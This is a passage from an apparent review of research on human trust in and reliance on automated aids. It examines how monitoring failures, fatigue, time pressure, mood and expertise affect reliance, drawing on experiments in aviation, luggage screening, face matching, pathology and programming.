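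Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For some participants, the automation caught 14 of them in every block, or 87.5%. For others, it always caught nine, or 56%. For the rest, it alternated between the two levels from one block to the next.

Failure detection did not differ significantly between people with constant and changing automation in the first block, but it did in every later one. Those with changing automation soon learned to watch it, and after the fourth block they detected more than 80% of the failures. Those with constant automation continued to miss most of them. The average detection rates usually quoted from the published experiment are 82% for changing automation and 33% for constant automation. When the experimenters shut the automation off for the last 20 minutes, people who had used constant automation improved but did not catch up with the others.

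In the second experiment, the gauges were the only task, and people detected failures very efficiently whether the automation's reliability was constant or changing. People had therefore missed failures earlier because they had other things to do, not because the gauges were too hard to read. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of a wider set of studies, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), also finds that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

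### Too much trust or a sensible division of attention

"Complacency" suggests that people miss failures because they trust the automation too much. The term came from aviation, where NASA's incident reporting system defined it as a self-satisfied lack of vigilance based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". That definition combines a belief about the system with a failure to watch it. A detection rate measures only the failure to watch, which may have causes other than that belief.

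Neville Moray, who had studied the pasteurization plant with Lee, objected to the term "complacency" in a 2000 paper with Toshiyuki Inagaki. They argued that even a person who divides their attention as well as possible will miss some failures, because nobody can look at everything at once. To show that someone is complacent, a researcher would have to work out how often that person should check the automation and then find that they check it less often.

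The instructions in the 1992 report support this objection. The experimenters told participants to focus on tracking and fuel because the monitoring task would be automated. They also told participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it. Participants who checked the gauges only occasionally were therefore at least partly following instructions.

Other results from the same experiment are harder to explain as a sensible division of attention. People with changing automation caught far more failures than people with constant automation, yet did not do significantly worse at the other tasks. People with constant automation could apparently have watched the gauges more closely without doing much worse at those tasks. Their detection of failures was also about the same whether the automation failed on two faults per block or on seven. According to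 the formula for when to check, those whose automation failed on seven had three and a half times as much to gain from looking, so they should have looked more.

People whose automation had constant reliability may not have known how often it failed. A fault they missed disappeared, and only a correct response produced feedback. A person who rarely looked at the gauges would therefore have seen few failures and had little reason to look more often. That person would trust the automation too much, but poor monitoring would be a cause of the excess trust as well as a result of it. People whose automation changed in reliability may have avoided this because a run of failures in the less reliable blocks alerted them.

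Trust ratings taken shortly before each failure would provide a better test. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, collected such ratings from 204 students in a simulation of air traffic control. The students had to prevent aircraft from coming too close together while also accepting aircraft into their sector and handing them on. For half of them, the automation resolved conflicts itself. For the other half, it only highlighted pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student had to judge whether they would conflict. Both kinds of automation handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly, and the students had to notice the other six themselves.

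Every three minutes, the simulation paused and the students rated their trust, workload, fatigue and engagement from 1 to 10. When their trust was higher than usual, students resolved more of the conflicts that the automation had missed. The opposite would be expected if people missed failures because they trusted too much. Following the traffic closely may have shown students that the automation was usually right, while also helping them notice its failures.

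This is evidence against excess trust as a general explanation, but the findings are inconsistent. In an earlier experiment by the same group, which used the automation that resolved conflicts by itself, people responded more slowly to failures after their trust had risen. Different ratings predicted performance in the two studies, so Griffiths and colleagues call for more research.

### Ability, fatigue and sleep loss

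How much attention a person can spare depends on the person as well as the task. Hoff and Bashir list attentional capacity as a situational factor, but it includes both lasting abilities and temporary states, and only the temporary states are strictly situational. For example, a pilot with an excellent working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a short time) may still be exhausted after a night flight.

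Griffiths and colleagues separated changes within a person from differences between people by comparing each rating with the person's own average, and each person's average with the group average. Suppose one student usually rates her fatigue at 3 and another usually rates his at 7, while the group average is 5. If both give a rating of 5, she is more tired than usual and he is less tired than usual. With only one rating from each person, researchers could not tell these cases apart.

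Lasting differences between people affect how they use automation, not just how much they rely on it. In an experiment with older adults, those with better working memory performed better when the automation was correct, but everyone did badly when it was wrong.

Attentional control is the ability to focus on one thing and switch to another when necessary. Chen and Terrence studied its effect in 2009 in a simulation where participants acted as a gunner while operating a robot. An aid alerted them to targets and was prone either to false alarms or to misses. False alarms did more harm to people who rated their attentional control as high, while misses did more harm to those who rated it as low.

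A likely reason is that people with good attentional control felt able to search for targets themselves, so when an aid kept giving false alarms, they ignored its alerts, including some genuine ones. People with poor control may have depended on the alerts to direct their attention and overlooked targets when the aid was silent. If so, attentional control affects compliance with alerts and reliance on silence differently, and an overall measure of use could hide this difference.

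*Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* links reliance to a gene for an enzyme that converts the brain chemical dopamine into noradrenaline. Participants made decisions with an aid that was 80% reliable. Bad advice reduced accuracy much more in one genetic group than in the other (p < .0001). The interaction between group and advice was large (partial η² = 0.34), whereas single genes usually have tiny effects on behaviour. Many early reports of larger effects did not replicate, so this result needs confirmation in a much bigger sample.

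Temporary states have more bearing on situational trust. In the air traffic experiment, students resolved fewer of the conflicts that the automation had missed when their workload had been higher than their own average or when they were more tired than usual. Students who were more tired than the rest of the group also resolved fewer. The type of automation did not change these relationships. Students rated their workload and tiredness before the failures, so the failures cannot have caused the ratings. But as in the aviator study, the researchers did not assign people to be busy or tired, and something else, such as waning interest in the task, could have affected both the ratings and the performance.

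The link with workload is also new. In the group's earlier experiment, workload did not predict how fast people responded to failures. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that response speed and the share of failures resolved may measure different problems, since a person can be slow to deal with a conflict or miss it entirely.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey manipulated tiredness directly in a 2011 experiment on sleep loss. Participants supervised a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Each did one session during the day and another at night, after more than 20 hours awake. At night they were more careful with the aid and less prone to complacency (accepting its diagnoses without checking them).

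As they took this extra care, their performance on a secondary task declined. People who know they are impaired may protect their most important task by neglecting less important ones, if they have any. Despite the extra care, sleep loss increased the risk that participants would perform worse when they had to go back to working without the aid. The tired students in the air traffic experiment also did worse when the automation left them to handle a conflict.

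## Time pressure

Time pressure means having too little time to do a task or to check it. It often accompanies heavy workload and difficult tasks, but it can occur without either. A proofreader with 20 seconds to read a page is under time pressure even if the page is easy and they have nothing else to do. A hard task can also come without time pressure, as when a mathematician spends years on a problem that has no deadline. In the experiments on workload, people doing several tasks at once also had less time for each, so time pressure may explain some of those results. To isolate time pressure, experimenters shorten the deadline and leave the task and the aid unchanged.

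### How a deadline could affect reliance

A deadline could change reliance in at least four ways, with different consequences for correct and wrong advice.

People under time pressure may not be able to work out their own answer. They then have little to weigh against the automation's advice, so they will probably follow it more often, whether it is right or wrong.

People under time pressure may have time to work out their own answer but not to check the aid's. If so, they will probably accept more wrong advice. Their use of correct advice should change little, because a check would normally have confirmed it. Cautious people might instead reject any advice they can't check, and so follow less advice, whether it is correct or wrong.

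People under time pressure may also settle for weaker evidence and decide based on whatever they see first. If they see the automation's advice first, they are likely to follow it more, whether it is right or wrong. If they see the raw data first, they may stick with their first impression and use the advice less.

Finally, time pressure may lower people's self-confidence, which would make them more willing to follow both correct and wrong advice. If so, their self-confidence ratings should fall as deadlines get shorter.

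Relying more on an aid under a deadline can improve accuracy. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time when unhurried but only 60% when rushed, and an aid is right 75% of the time in both cases. If they must choose between the two answers, they should use their own when they have time and the aid's when they are rushed. Following the aid when rushed would raise their accuracy from 60% to 75%, even though they would also accept more of its mistakes.

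### Luggage screening

Time pressure could improve people's performance with a reliable aid, because they often overrule it when they shouldn't and a deadline leaves them less time to reconsider its advice. In *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008), Rice and colleagues linked dependence on automation to better performance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper for the finding that people depend more on automation when time is short. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2009 paper by Rice, Keller and others for the same finding.

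Later experiments on luggage screening found no such improvement. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave participants either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid and some had a less reliable one. In the first experiment, the aid gave its advice before participants inspected the image, and the shorter deadline harmed performance with or without an aid. In the second, the advice came after the inspection, and the shorter deadline harmed the performance of only those working alone. People with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done by itself.

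The advice therefore seems to have compensated for time pressure only when people had already inspected for themselves. After a rushed inspection, people may know how unsure they are and welcome the advice. If they see the advice first, they may spend the few seconds available trying to check it, and overrule it because they misread something. But these results come from two separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

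Other researchers disagree about what these experiments show. Rosbach and colleagues cite them as evidence that people rely less on automation under time pressure. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) points out that participants agreed with many incorrect recommendations, and suggests that time pressure may increase over-reliance. Accuracy alone can't settle the disagreement, because hurried people make more mistakes of their own, so their accuracy could fall whether they followed the aid more or less.

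Experimenters can also measure how much people check. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) had people uncover each X-ray with the mouse, to record how much of it they saw before deciding. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey found that people doing a simulated medical search task searched less under time pressure and less when they had an aid. Time pressure made people worse at detecting targets when they had no aid, but not when they had a highly reliable one.

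Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, interpret the reduced searching as a sign of greater reliance. But people with less time will search less even if they ignore the aid. The evidence for greater reliance would be better if the aid reduced searching more under a short deadline than under a long one.

### Explanations under a deadline

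If hurried people have trouble checking advice, a clear explanation might help. Tatasciore and Loft tested this in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024). Participants chose the better of two uninhabited vehicles for each mission, considering arrival time, fuel use, how easily others could detect each vehicle, and conditions such as rain. An aid recommended one vehicle, and participants had 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject its advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), a follow-up with the same task, the aid was right 75% of the time.

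With only 12 seconds, participants were worse at telling when to accept the advice and when to reject it. Salatino and colleagues report that people detected a smaller share of the aid's errors, which fits the idea that they had too little time to check. Participants also reported a higher workload. This doesn't necessarily mean the work took more mental effort, because workload questionnaires such as the NASA-TLX include a question about time pressure.

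More transparent advice, which showed how the aid had reached its recommendation, improved people's decisions and raised their trust, but it did not reduce the harm done by the short deadline. One likely reason is that explanations take time to read. Transparency also made people more inclined to agree with the aid. In the follow-up, it helped them accept correct advice more than it helped them reject wrong advice.

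### Matching faces

Hua and colleagues measured reliance more directly, by recording people's answers before and after they saw the advice. In their experiment, 129 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer and then gave a final answer. The experimenters had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

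| Viewing time | Correct before advice | Correct after advice | Gain (percentage points) | Trials on which people changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 | 14.8% |

(The figures for accuracy before advice follow from the averages that Hua and colleagues report.)

People changed their answers more often after seeing the photographs for two seconds than for ten (p = .005), and they gained more from the system's advice (p = .005), so the extra reliance helped on average. Even so, people with two seconds would have done far better by following the advice every time.

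Hurried people changed their answers more often partly because they made more mistakes and so more frequently disagreed with the system. The published figures imply that people disagreed with it on roughly 33% of trials after ten seconds of viewing and 36% after two. They switched to its answer in about 45% of those cases after ten seconds and 49% after two. About half of the rise in changed answers therefore came from more frequent disagreement, and half from a greater readiness to switch when they disagreed.

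The deadline limited only how long participants could look at the photographs. They could take as long as they liked to answer, but could not look at the faces again after seeing the advice, however long they had first viewed them. The experiment therefore mainly tested the effect of having too little time to form an answer, rather than too little time to check the aid's answer.

Lower confidence does not seem to explain the result. People were much more likely to switch when they had guessed than when they were sure, but their confidence was fairly similar across the three viewing times. Like the people in Patton's warehouse experiment, they may not have noticed how much worse they were doing.

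When the system was wrong, its advice made people less accurate at every viewing time. Their share of correct answers fell by 44% after two seconds of viewing, 45% after five and 31% after ten, but these differences between viewing times were not significant (p = .29). This is only weak evidence that haste does not make people more vulnerable to bad advice, because the system made just two errors at each viewing time. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with an easier set of faces, had also found the predicted pattern of gains, but the pattern was not statistically significant.

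### Pathologists and the weight of advice

Rosbach and colleagues studied time pressure among 28 pathology experts, just over half of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. This estimate matters because a genetic test can miss a mutation if too few of the cells in a sample come from the tumour. The experts first worked alone. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with predictions from an AI program, which were highly accurate for about half of the images and substantially wrong for the rest. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

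The weight of advice, which Bogert and colleagues used in their crowd-counting experiments, has this formula:

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

Here I is the initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. If a pathologist first estimates 30%, the AI predicts 50% and the pathologist's final estimate is 40%, the weight of advice is (40 − 30) / (50 − 30), or 0.5. A final estimate of 60% would give 1.5 because the pathologist moved past the advice, and a final estimate of 20% would give −0.5 because they moved away from it.

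Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always falls between 0 and 1:

normalised weight = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

In the example, this is also 0.5 for a final estimate of 40%, but 0.75 for 60% and 0.25 for 20%. It therefore does not show whether a person moved towards the advice or away from it.

The mean normalised weight rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = .017). A rise of this size could be entirely sensible. If the errors of two estimates are unrelated, the best weight to give the advice is:

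best weight = p² / (p² + a²)

Here p is the size of the person's typical error and a is the size of the aid's. When the experts worked alone, their estimates were off by an average of 13.55 percentage points without the countdown and 15.29 with it. If the AI's typical error had been 13.55 points, the best weight would have risen from 0.50 to 0.56, almost exactly the change that occurred. But the AI was much more accurate on some images than on others, so the best weight varied between images.

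Experts using the AI had an average error of 11.74 points without the countdown and 12.23 with it. Hurried experts with the AI were slightly more accurate than unhurried experts without it. The AI appeared to help more under time pressure, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .46).

To study harmful reliance, Rosbach and colleagues counted cases in which an expert had correctly placed an image above or below 25% tumour cells, then switched to the wrong side in agreement with a wrong AI prediction. This happened in 38 of the 560 judgements made with the AI (about 7%), 19 with a countdown and 19 without. The average error in these cases was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, and they conclude that time pressure made the problem more severe. But with so few cases, this 8-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points and could easily be due to chance.

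The two-week gap between the estimates makes the main result uncertain too. An expert who ignored the AI might still estimate 30% the first time and 40% the second, because people are inconsistent at this task. If the AI had predicted 50%, the normalised weight would be 0.5 rather than 0. The measure can't fall below zero, so inconsistency makes reliance look greater than it is, and hurried estimates may well be less consistent.

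A second analysis used regression to predict the final estimate from the initial one and the AI's prediction. The coefficient for the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it. This method tracks the direction in which people moved, but it can't separate the AI's influence from the effect of a second look at the image. A second look would tend to bring an expert closer to an accurate prediction even without seeing that prediction. If some experts had judged the images twice without the AI, researchers could tell how much of the shift was due to its advice.

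### Programming with a shorter time limit

The time limits in these experiments were only seconds long. Padmakumar and colleagues studied longer ones by giving 40 freelance developers either one hour or four hours to build a small web application, such as a break timer or a recipe finder. The developers could use any AI tools they liked, and software recorded their screens, keystrokes and mouse clicks.

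From each recording, a program worked out the steps that the developer had taken. A language model then estimated the steps that an average person would have needed to do the AI-assisted parts by hand. The offloading score is the share of steps that the AI saved:

offloading score = (m − n) / m

n is the number of steps in the recorded work, and m is the estimated number without AI. A developer who took 60 steps and would have needed 100 without AI would score 0.4.

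| Measure | One hour | Four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Offloading score | 0.451 | 0.308 |
| Interactions in which the AI carried out part of the work | 38.5% | 29.6% |
| Interactions in which the AI helped with planning | 33.3% | 39.8% |
| Interactions after which developers reused the output almost unchanged | 25.6% | 11.9% |
| Interactions after which developers left the output unused | 15.6% | 22.8% |

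The difference in the offloading score was significant (p = .018). The developers with one hour also delegated more of the execution and were about twice as likely to reuse the AI's output with little change. 15% of their final code came from AI, compared with 5% for the other group, but this difference was not quite significant (p = .072).

Padmakumar and colleagues designed the experiment to test the new score, not the effect of time pressure. They assumed from earlier research that a shorter limit increases reliance, so they took the rise in the score as evidence that it works. The same result can't fully establish both that the score is valid and that time pressure increased reliance. The changes in delegation and reuse are more direct evidence that reliance increased, though a language model also classified those interactions.

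The developers with more time did not clearly use AI less. Those with four hours took about as many AI-assisted steps as those with one hour (18 compared with 17), but they took more steps by hand (157 compared with 132). They may have spent the extra time testing and polishing their work, which would lower their score because AI did a smaller share of a larger job.

The experiment also doesn't show that the greater reliance was harmful. The developers answered questions about how their own code worked, and those with higher offloading scores did slightly worse (r = −.145), but with 40 people a correlation this weak could easily be due to chance. The correlation strengthened to −.44 when Padmakumar and colleagues left out a cluster of people who had relied heavily on AI and still understood their code well. But they identified that cluster from the results, and removing people who don't fit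 a pattern makes the pattern look stronger.

### Does time pressure change trust?

None of these experiments shows that time pressure changes trust, but hardly any of them tested whether it does. Hua et al. and Rosbach et al. inferred reliance from people's answers and did not compare trust ratings under different deadlines. Tatasciore and Loft report that transparency raised trust, but they report effects of time pressure only on accuracy and workload.

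Padmakumar and colleagues asked developers to rate their trust after finishing, but related the ratings to the offloading score, not to the time limit. Trust was almost uncorrelated with the score (r = −.07), but 35 of the 40 developers rated their trust at 4 or 5 out of 5, so the ratings varied too little to show much about whether the two are connected.

Time pressure did slightly reduce people's sense of responsibility. Salatino and colleagues had 36 military cadets and officers decide whether to launch simulated drone attacks, with either 4 or 15 seconds for each decision. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated their responsibility at an average of 70.8 under the short deadline and 73.3 under the long one (p = .01). These averages include decisions made without AI, so they don't show that hurried people shifted responsibility onto the machine. The researchers had predicted that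 hurried participants would rely more on the AI's advice, but they analysed how often participants attacked, not how often they followed the advice.

Hoff and Bashir list time constraints among the conditions that affect reliance without directly affecting trust. The evidence is compatible with this, but mainly because researchers have rarely compared trust under different deadlines. Time pressure could still raise trust indirectly by making people miss an aid's errors, and people in Tatasciore and Loft's experiment seem to have caught fewer of the aid's errors when they had less time. The effect on trust might take many trials to build up. To detect it, experimenters could have two groups use the same aid under different deadlines, then ask both to rate their trust and estimate how often the aid had been wrong.

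In most of these experiments, the advice appeared on the screen without any effort from the participant, so the results could not have shown whether time pressure also stops people from setting up automation. The developers did have to write prompts and read the replies, but those with one hour still relied on AI more, presumably because it saved them more time than it took.

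## Mood and emotion

Unlike workload, difficulty and time pressure, mood changes neither the task nor the time available for it. A cheerful radiologist and a gloomy one can have the same scans, deadline and diagnostic software. If their moods lead them to use the software differently, it must be because mood affects how they see the software, how they see themselves or how much effort they make.

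### Mood, emotion and liking

Mood here means a passing state that the automation did not cause. Suppose a nurse arrives at work happy because her daughter has passed an exam, then gets annoyed when an infusion pump gives three false alarms. Xu (2016), in *Affective Process in Multi-User Interaction and Trust in Shared Technology*, calls feelings caused by the technology, like her annoyance, integral, and unrelated feelings, like her happiness, incidental. Emotions are shorter and stronger than moods and have a specific object, but they too can be incidental, as when someone is still angry about a parking ticket.

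Liking is an attitude towards the system itself, so a nurse may like a pump's clear display even when in a bad mood. Lasting cheerfulness is a trait and belongs with dispositional trust. Naturally cheerful people might also rate machines generously, which would produce a correlation between mood and trust even if passing moods had no effect. Experimenters therefore try to induce moods instead of only measuring them.

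Studies of emotion and trust often examine feelings that the system provokes. Avetisian, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Anticipated emotions associated with trust in autonomous vehicles*, showed 105 people videos of self-driving vehicles. Some saw the vehicles avoid accidents, and others saw one crash into an overturned truck. Those who saw the crash trusted the vehicles less and reported more fear (5.57 compared with 3.64). Avetisian and colleagues conclude that trust improves people's emotions, but the crash may have caused both the fear and the distrust. They used a questionnaire on situational trust, but the change was in learned trust because the viewers had learned something about the vehicles.

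### Feelings as information

Lee and See describe an attitude as an affective evaluation of beliefs, so trust, as an attitude, involves feeling by definition. They also argue that people come to trust automation partly through affective processes, alongside analytic ones (reasoning about what the system does) and analogical ones (such as going by its reputation).

This does not imply that unrelated moods affect trust. Alarm at a car's sudden swerve is a reasonable ground for distrusting the car, but sadness about a film would lower trust only if people mistook it for a reaction to the car. The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed in 1983 that people make this kind of mistake. For example, people asked how satisfied they are with their lives may consult their present mood, which depends partly on the weather. The psychologist Joseph Forgas suggests that a bad mood might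 likewise work as a warning signal that makes people less trusting.

Experiments on trust between people support the idea. Dunn and Schweitzer (2005) found that pleasant incidental emotions raised trust in another person and unpleasant ones lowered it. The effect disappeared when participants were aware that their feelings were unrelated to the judgement, as would be expected if they had been misreading those feelings. Anger and gratitude, which are usually directed at another person, affected trust more than pride, guilt or sadness did. Similarly, Gino and Schweitzer (2008) found that grateful people were more receptive to advice than people in a neutral state, and angry people were less receptive. Grateful people also made more accurate judgements because they used the advice more.

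If people treat mood as evidence, it should matter most when they have little other evidence. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time, and a person gives their mood as much weight as four observed recommendations. A happy person then judges the aid as if they had seen four extra correct recommendations, and an unhappy person as if they had seen four extra wrong ones. After ten recommendations, eight of them correct, the happy person estimates the aid's accuracy at (8 + 4) / 14, or 86%, and the unhappy person estimates it at 8 / 14, or 57%. After 60 recommendations, their estimates are 81% and 75%, so the gap has shrunk from 29 points to six.

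Forgas's affect infusion model (1995) predicts that mood should have little influence on judgment when people can recall an existing opinion or follow a set procedure. An operator who has used the same alarm for ten years, or who must choose whichever of two devices has the lower error rate, has little need to rely on their feelings.

Mood may also change how people make judgments. According to Xu, people in a good mood tend to rely on simple rules and stereotypes, while people in a bad mood examine the evidence more closely. A happy operator might therefore check an aid less, making their trust less accurate, though not necessarily higher. The little evidence on automation suggests the opposite. In a 2012 study by Niederée and colleagues, 24 students monitored a system that controlled an aircraft's pitch, and those in a better mood made fewer repeated, unnecessary corrections.

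### Pictures, film clips and decision aids

In *Accounting for the human in cyberspace*, Stokes, Lyons and colleagues (2010) tested whether mood affects trust in automation. They showed 76 people from an Air Force base either pleasant or unpleasant pictures from a standard set for inducing moods. The participants then did three sessions of a simulated convoy task with an automated decision aid. People who had seen the pleasant pictures trusted the aid more, but the difference was significant only in the first session.

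In a simple comparison of two groups of 38, a difference must be at least 0.46 standard deviations to be significant. The difference observed in the first session was therefore probably at least that large, which is a moderate effect. However, small experiments that reach significance tend to overestimate the true effect.

The calculation above would predict a fading effect, since participants had seen more of the aid's performance by the later sessions. But participants saw the pictures during training, so the mood itself may have worn off. The experiment may also have missed a smaller effect that persisted. If the true difference was 0.3 standard deviations, each session had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. As Xu points out, the experiment also had no neutral group, so it can't show whether the pleasant pictures raised trust, the unpleasant ones lowered it, or both.

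Merritt (2011), in *Affective Processes in Human–Automation Interactions*, used film clips to put 130 students in a positive or negative mood. The students then looked for weapons in 60 X-ray images of luggage, with advice from a fictitious automated system. At five points, Merritt measured how much the students trusted, liked and relied on the system, and how accurate they judged the system and themselves to be.

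Happier students trusted and liked the system more throughout the task. According to Xu, however, happiness was the only specific feeling related to trust, and overall mood was unrelated to it. With 130 people, a simple correlation of about .17 is enough to be significant, though it would account for only 3% of the variation in trust. Testing several feelings separately also makes it more likely that one will appear related to trust by chance.

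### From mood to reliance

These results suggest that a good mood makes people like a system, that liking it makes them trust it, and that trusting it makes them rely on it. Merritt's experiment supports some of these steps better than others.

| Link | Result | Manipulated or measured |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness to liking | Positive throughout the task | Clips manipulated mood, but the result concerns measured happiness |
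| Happiness to trust | Positive throughout the task | Clips manipulated mood, but the result concerns measured happiness |
| Liking to reliance | Significant only early in the task | Both measured |
| Trust to reliance | Significant only later in the task | Both measured |

Merritt changed only the students' mood, so the links from liking and trust to reliance are correlations. The links from happiness are also less secure than the use of film clips suggests, because students who watched the same clip could differ in happiness for other reasons, including temperament. The results fit equally well whether liking leads to trust or happiness raises the two separately, with liking affecting reliance at first and trust affecting it later. To show that liking leads to trust, an experimenter would have to change liking independently, for instance by giving two groups the same aid, one with a friendly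 interface and the other with an unfriendly one.

Other studies offer some support for the early role of liking. In Merritt, Sinha and colleagues' *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, participants received advice on X-ray images from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. The advisor they liked more influenced them more, but only in the first half of the task. In *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, Drzakowski (2005) studied 253 undergraduates who could choose whether to use an automatic luggage screener. Trust in the screener and feelings towards it were each linked to its use. Liking therefore seems to be distinct from trust. A person might choose a system because it is pleasant to use, without expecting it to do the job better.

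Mood would in any case have little effect on reliance if it acted through a long chain. Suppose the chain has three links, each with a standardized coefficient of 0.3, a respectable size for this kind of research. A rise of one standard deviation in mood would then change reliance by 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027 standard deviations. An experimenter would need more than 10,000 people for a good chance of detecting a correlation that small. An ordinary laboratory experiment that finds no effect on reliance therefore can't rule out the chain, but an effect of that size would hardly matter in practice.

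### Later experiments

Xu's experiment included a neutral group, which Stokes and colleagues lacked. Fifty-four people worked in pairs on three tasks from the NASA battery, with one person at the controls and the other watching and advising. Before each of three six-minute trials, the participants looked at ten pleasant, neutral or unpleasant pictures for ten seconds each. As a pretext, Xu asked them whether each photograph came from a digital or a film camera. After each trial, they filled in the Checklist for Trust.

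The pictures had no significant effect on trust (p = .83), but making the technology less reliable lowered trust by about half a standard deviation. The experiment had only 27 pairs across three moods, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

Xu also used software to measure joy in the participants' faces. People who had seen pleasant pictures showed more joy on average in the last minute of the task, and people who showed more joy reported more trust. The indirect effect of the pictures on trust through joy was 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.78). But Xu did not manipulate joy during the task, and a trial that went well could have produced both joy and trust. Unreliable technology reduced both, which fits this explanation. The indirect effect also disappeared when Xu used each person's peak joy instead of the average.

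Anger had a narrow effect in *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* (2023). Forty-eight students spent 12 minutes on a writing task that made them happy, angry or neither, and then used a driving simulator with a talking assistant. Angry students agreed less that they would feel a loss if they could no longer use the assistant, with a mean rating of 1.29, compared with 2.40 for neutral students and 2.47 for happy ones (p = .025). This was one of several statements the students rated, so the difference could be due to chance. The statement also measures attachment, which is closer to liking the assistant than to expecting it to help.

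Stanford University researchers found a result that the feelings-as-information account does not predict. They studied 63 people who used a simulated smart speaker with pre-recorded answers, according to the trade publication Electronics360 (2020). Among those who said the speaker had met their expectations, people in a good or bad mood trusted it more than people in a neutral mood (Stanford News, 2020). The researchers had expected sadness to make people suspicious. The comparison excludes people the speaker had disappointed, and mood may have influenced who felt disappointed, so the remaining groups may have differed in other ways.

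The closest recent test of Merritt's findings is a dissertation that Merritt supervised, *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation* (Shirase, 2026). It also used an X-ray screening aid and examined happiness, interest, anger, sadness and fear. Shirase induced some of these emotions but found no significant relationship between emotion and either trust in the aid or reliance on it. But participants' general propensity to trust machines strongly predicted their initial trust.

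The evidence that mood affects trust in automation is therefore weak. Among these experiments, only Stokes and colleagues found a straightforward difference in overall trust between people assigned to different moods, and it appeared in only one of three sessions. The experiments don't rule out a small effect on first impressions of an unfamiliar system, but they give little reason to expect a lasting one.

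### Fear in an emergency

Emergencies are hard to analyze because mood, risk and workload all change together. For example, a pilot with an engine fire must decide whether to follow the software's recommended procedure. The pilot's fear is an incidental emotion with respect to trust in the software, because the fire caused it, not the software.

Dunn and Schweitzer found that feelings stop affecting trust when people know the feelings are irrelevant. A pilot frightened by an engine fire would trust the software less if they read the fear as a sign that something was wrong with it, but the cause of the fear is obvious. Such fear might therefore distort trust less than a vague unease with no clear source.

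Fear could also change reliance by lowering self-confidence. Suppose the pilot's trust falls from 6 to 5 on a ten-point scale, while self-confidence falls from 6 to 4. Trust minus self-confidence rises from 0 to 1, so the pilot becomes more likely to use the software despite trusting it less. The extra workload and the shortage of time would also make the pilot more likely to use it. The greater risk might instead raise trust, as it may have done for busy participants in Sato and colleagues' cockpit experiment, where the stakes were much lower.

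Studies of anxiety in automated cars offer some evidence about fear. *Scared to Trust?* reports a correlation of −.40 between people's anxiety at the time and their trust in an automated driving system, while general positive and negative moods were not significantly related to trust. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception and System Performance in Automated Driving* (2025) cites earlier findings that anxiety and discomfort reduce trust more strongly than positive emotions build it. But the distrust may cause the anxiety, since a passenger who distrusts a self-driving car has good reason to be anxious in it. Distrust of the software would not explain the pilot's fear, which is of the fire.

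An experimenter could separate these influences by frightening people without changing their task, for example with the threat of a mild electric shock at random moments. Half of the participants would face the threat, and within each half the experimenter would vary the workload and the seriousness of a mistake independently. Participants would quickly rate their trust and self-confidence aloud as they worked, because stopping to fill in a questionnaire would give them time to calm down. In a further condition, unsettling background music could replace the threat of shocks, to test whether fear lowers trust more when people don't know where it comes from.

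## Expertise in the task

Expertise is knowledge of a task's domain, such as a radiologist's knowledge of X-rays. It could make people rely on automation less, because they can do the task without it, or rely on it better, because they can tell when it is wrong.

Expertise in a task is separate from experience with a particular system. A radiologist with 20 years of practice is an expert on chest X-rays but has never used the diagnostic software her hospital just installed. Her experience with it will shape her learned trust. Expertise also differs from familiarity with AI in general, since a programmer may know how image-recognition software works but be unable to find a collapsed lung on an X-ray. It differs from self-confidence too, because people can underestimate or overestimate their own ability.

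Although expertise changes slowly, it counts as a situational factor because it depends on the task as well as the person. A radiologist, for example, is close to a novice when she looks at a skin biopsy. However, most experimenters compare experts with non-experts instead of testing the same people on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, so the two groups may also differ in age, training or attitudes to technology.

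### Less reliance or better reliance

To tell the two predictions apart, experimenters need to give people both correct and wrong advice and know what each person thought before seeing the advice. The invented figures below show how often three people switch to an aid's answer after first giving a different one.

| | Switches when the aid is right | Switches when the aid is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 60% | 60% |
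| Expert who relies less | 30% | 30% |
| Expert who relies better | 60% | 20% |

If the aid is right in half of these disagreements, the first expert switches 30% of the time overall and the second 40%, compared with 60% for the novice. A researcher who recorded only these overall rates would conclude that both experts relied on the aid less than the novice did, and would miss that the first expert rejects good advice along with the bad, while the second still benefits from the good advice.

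### Chest X-rays

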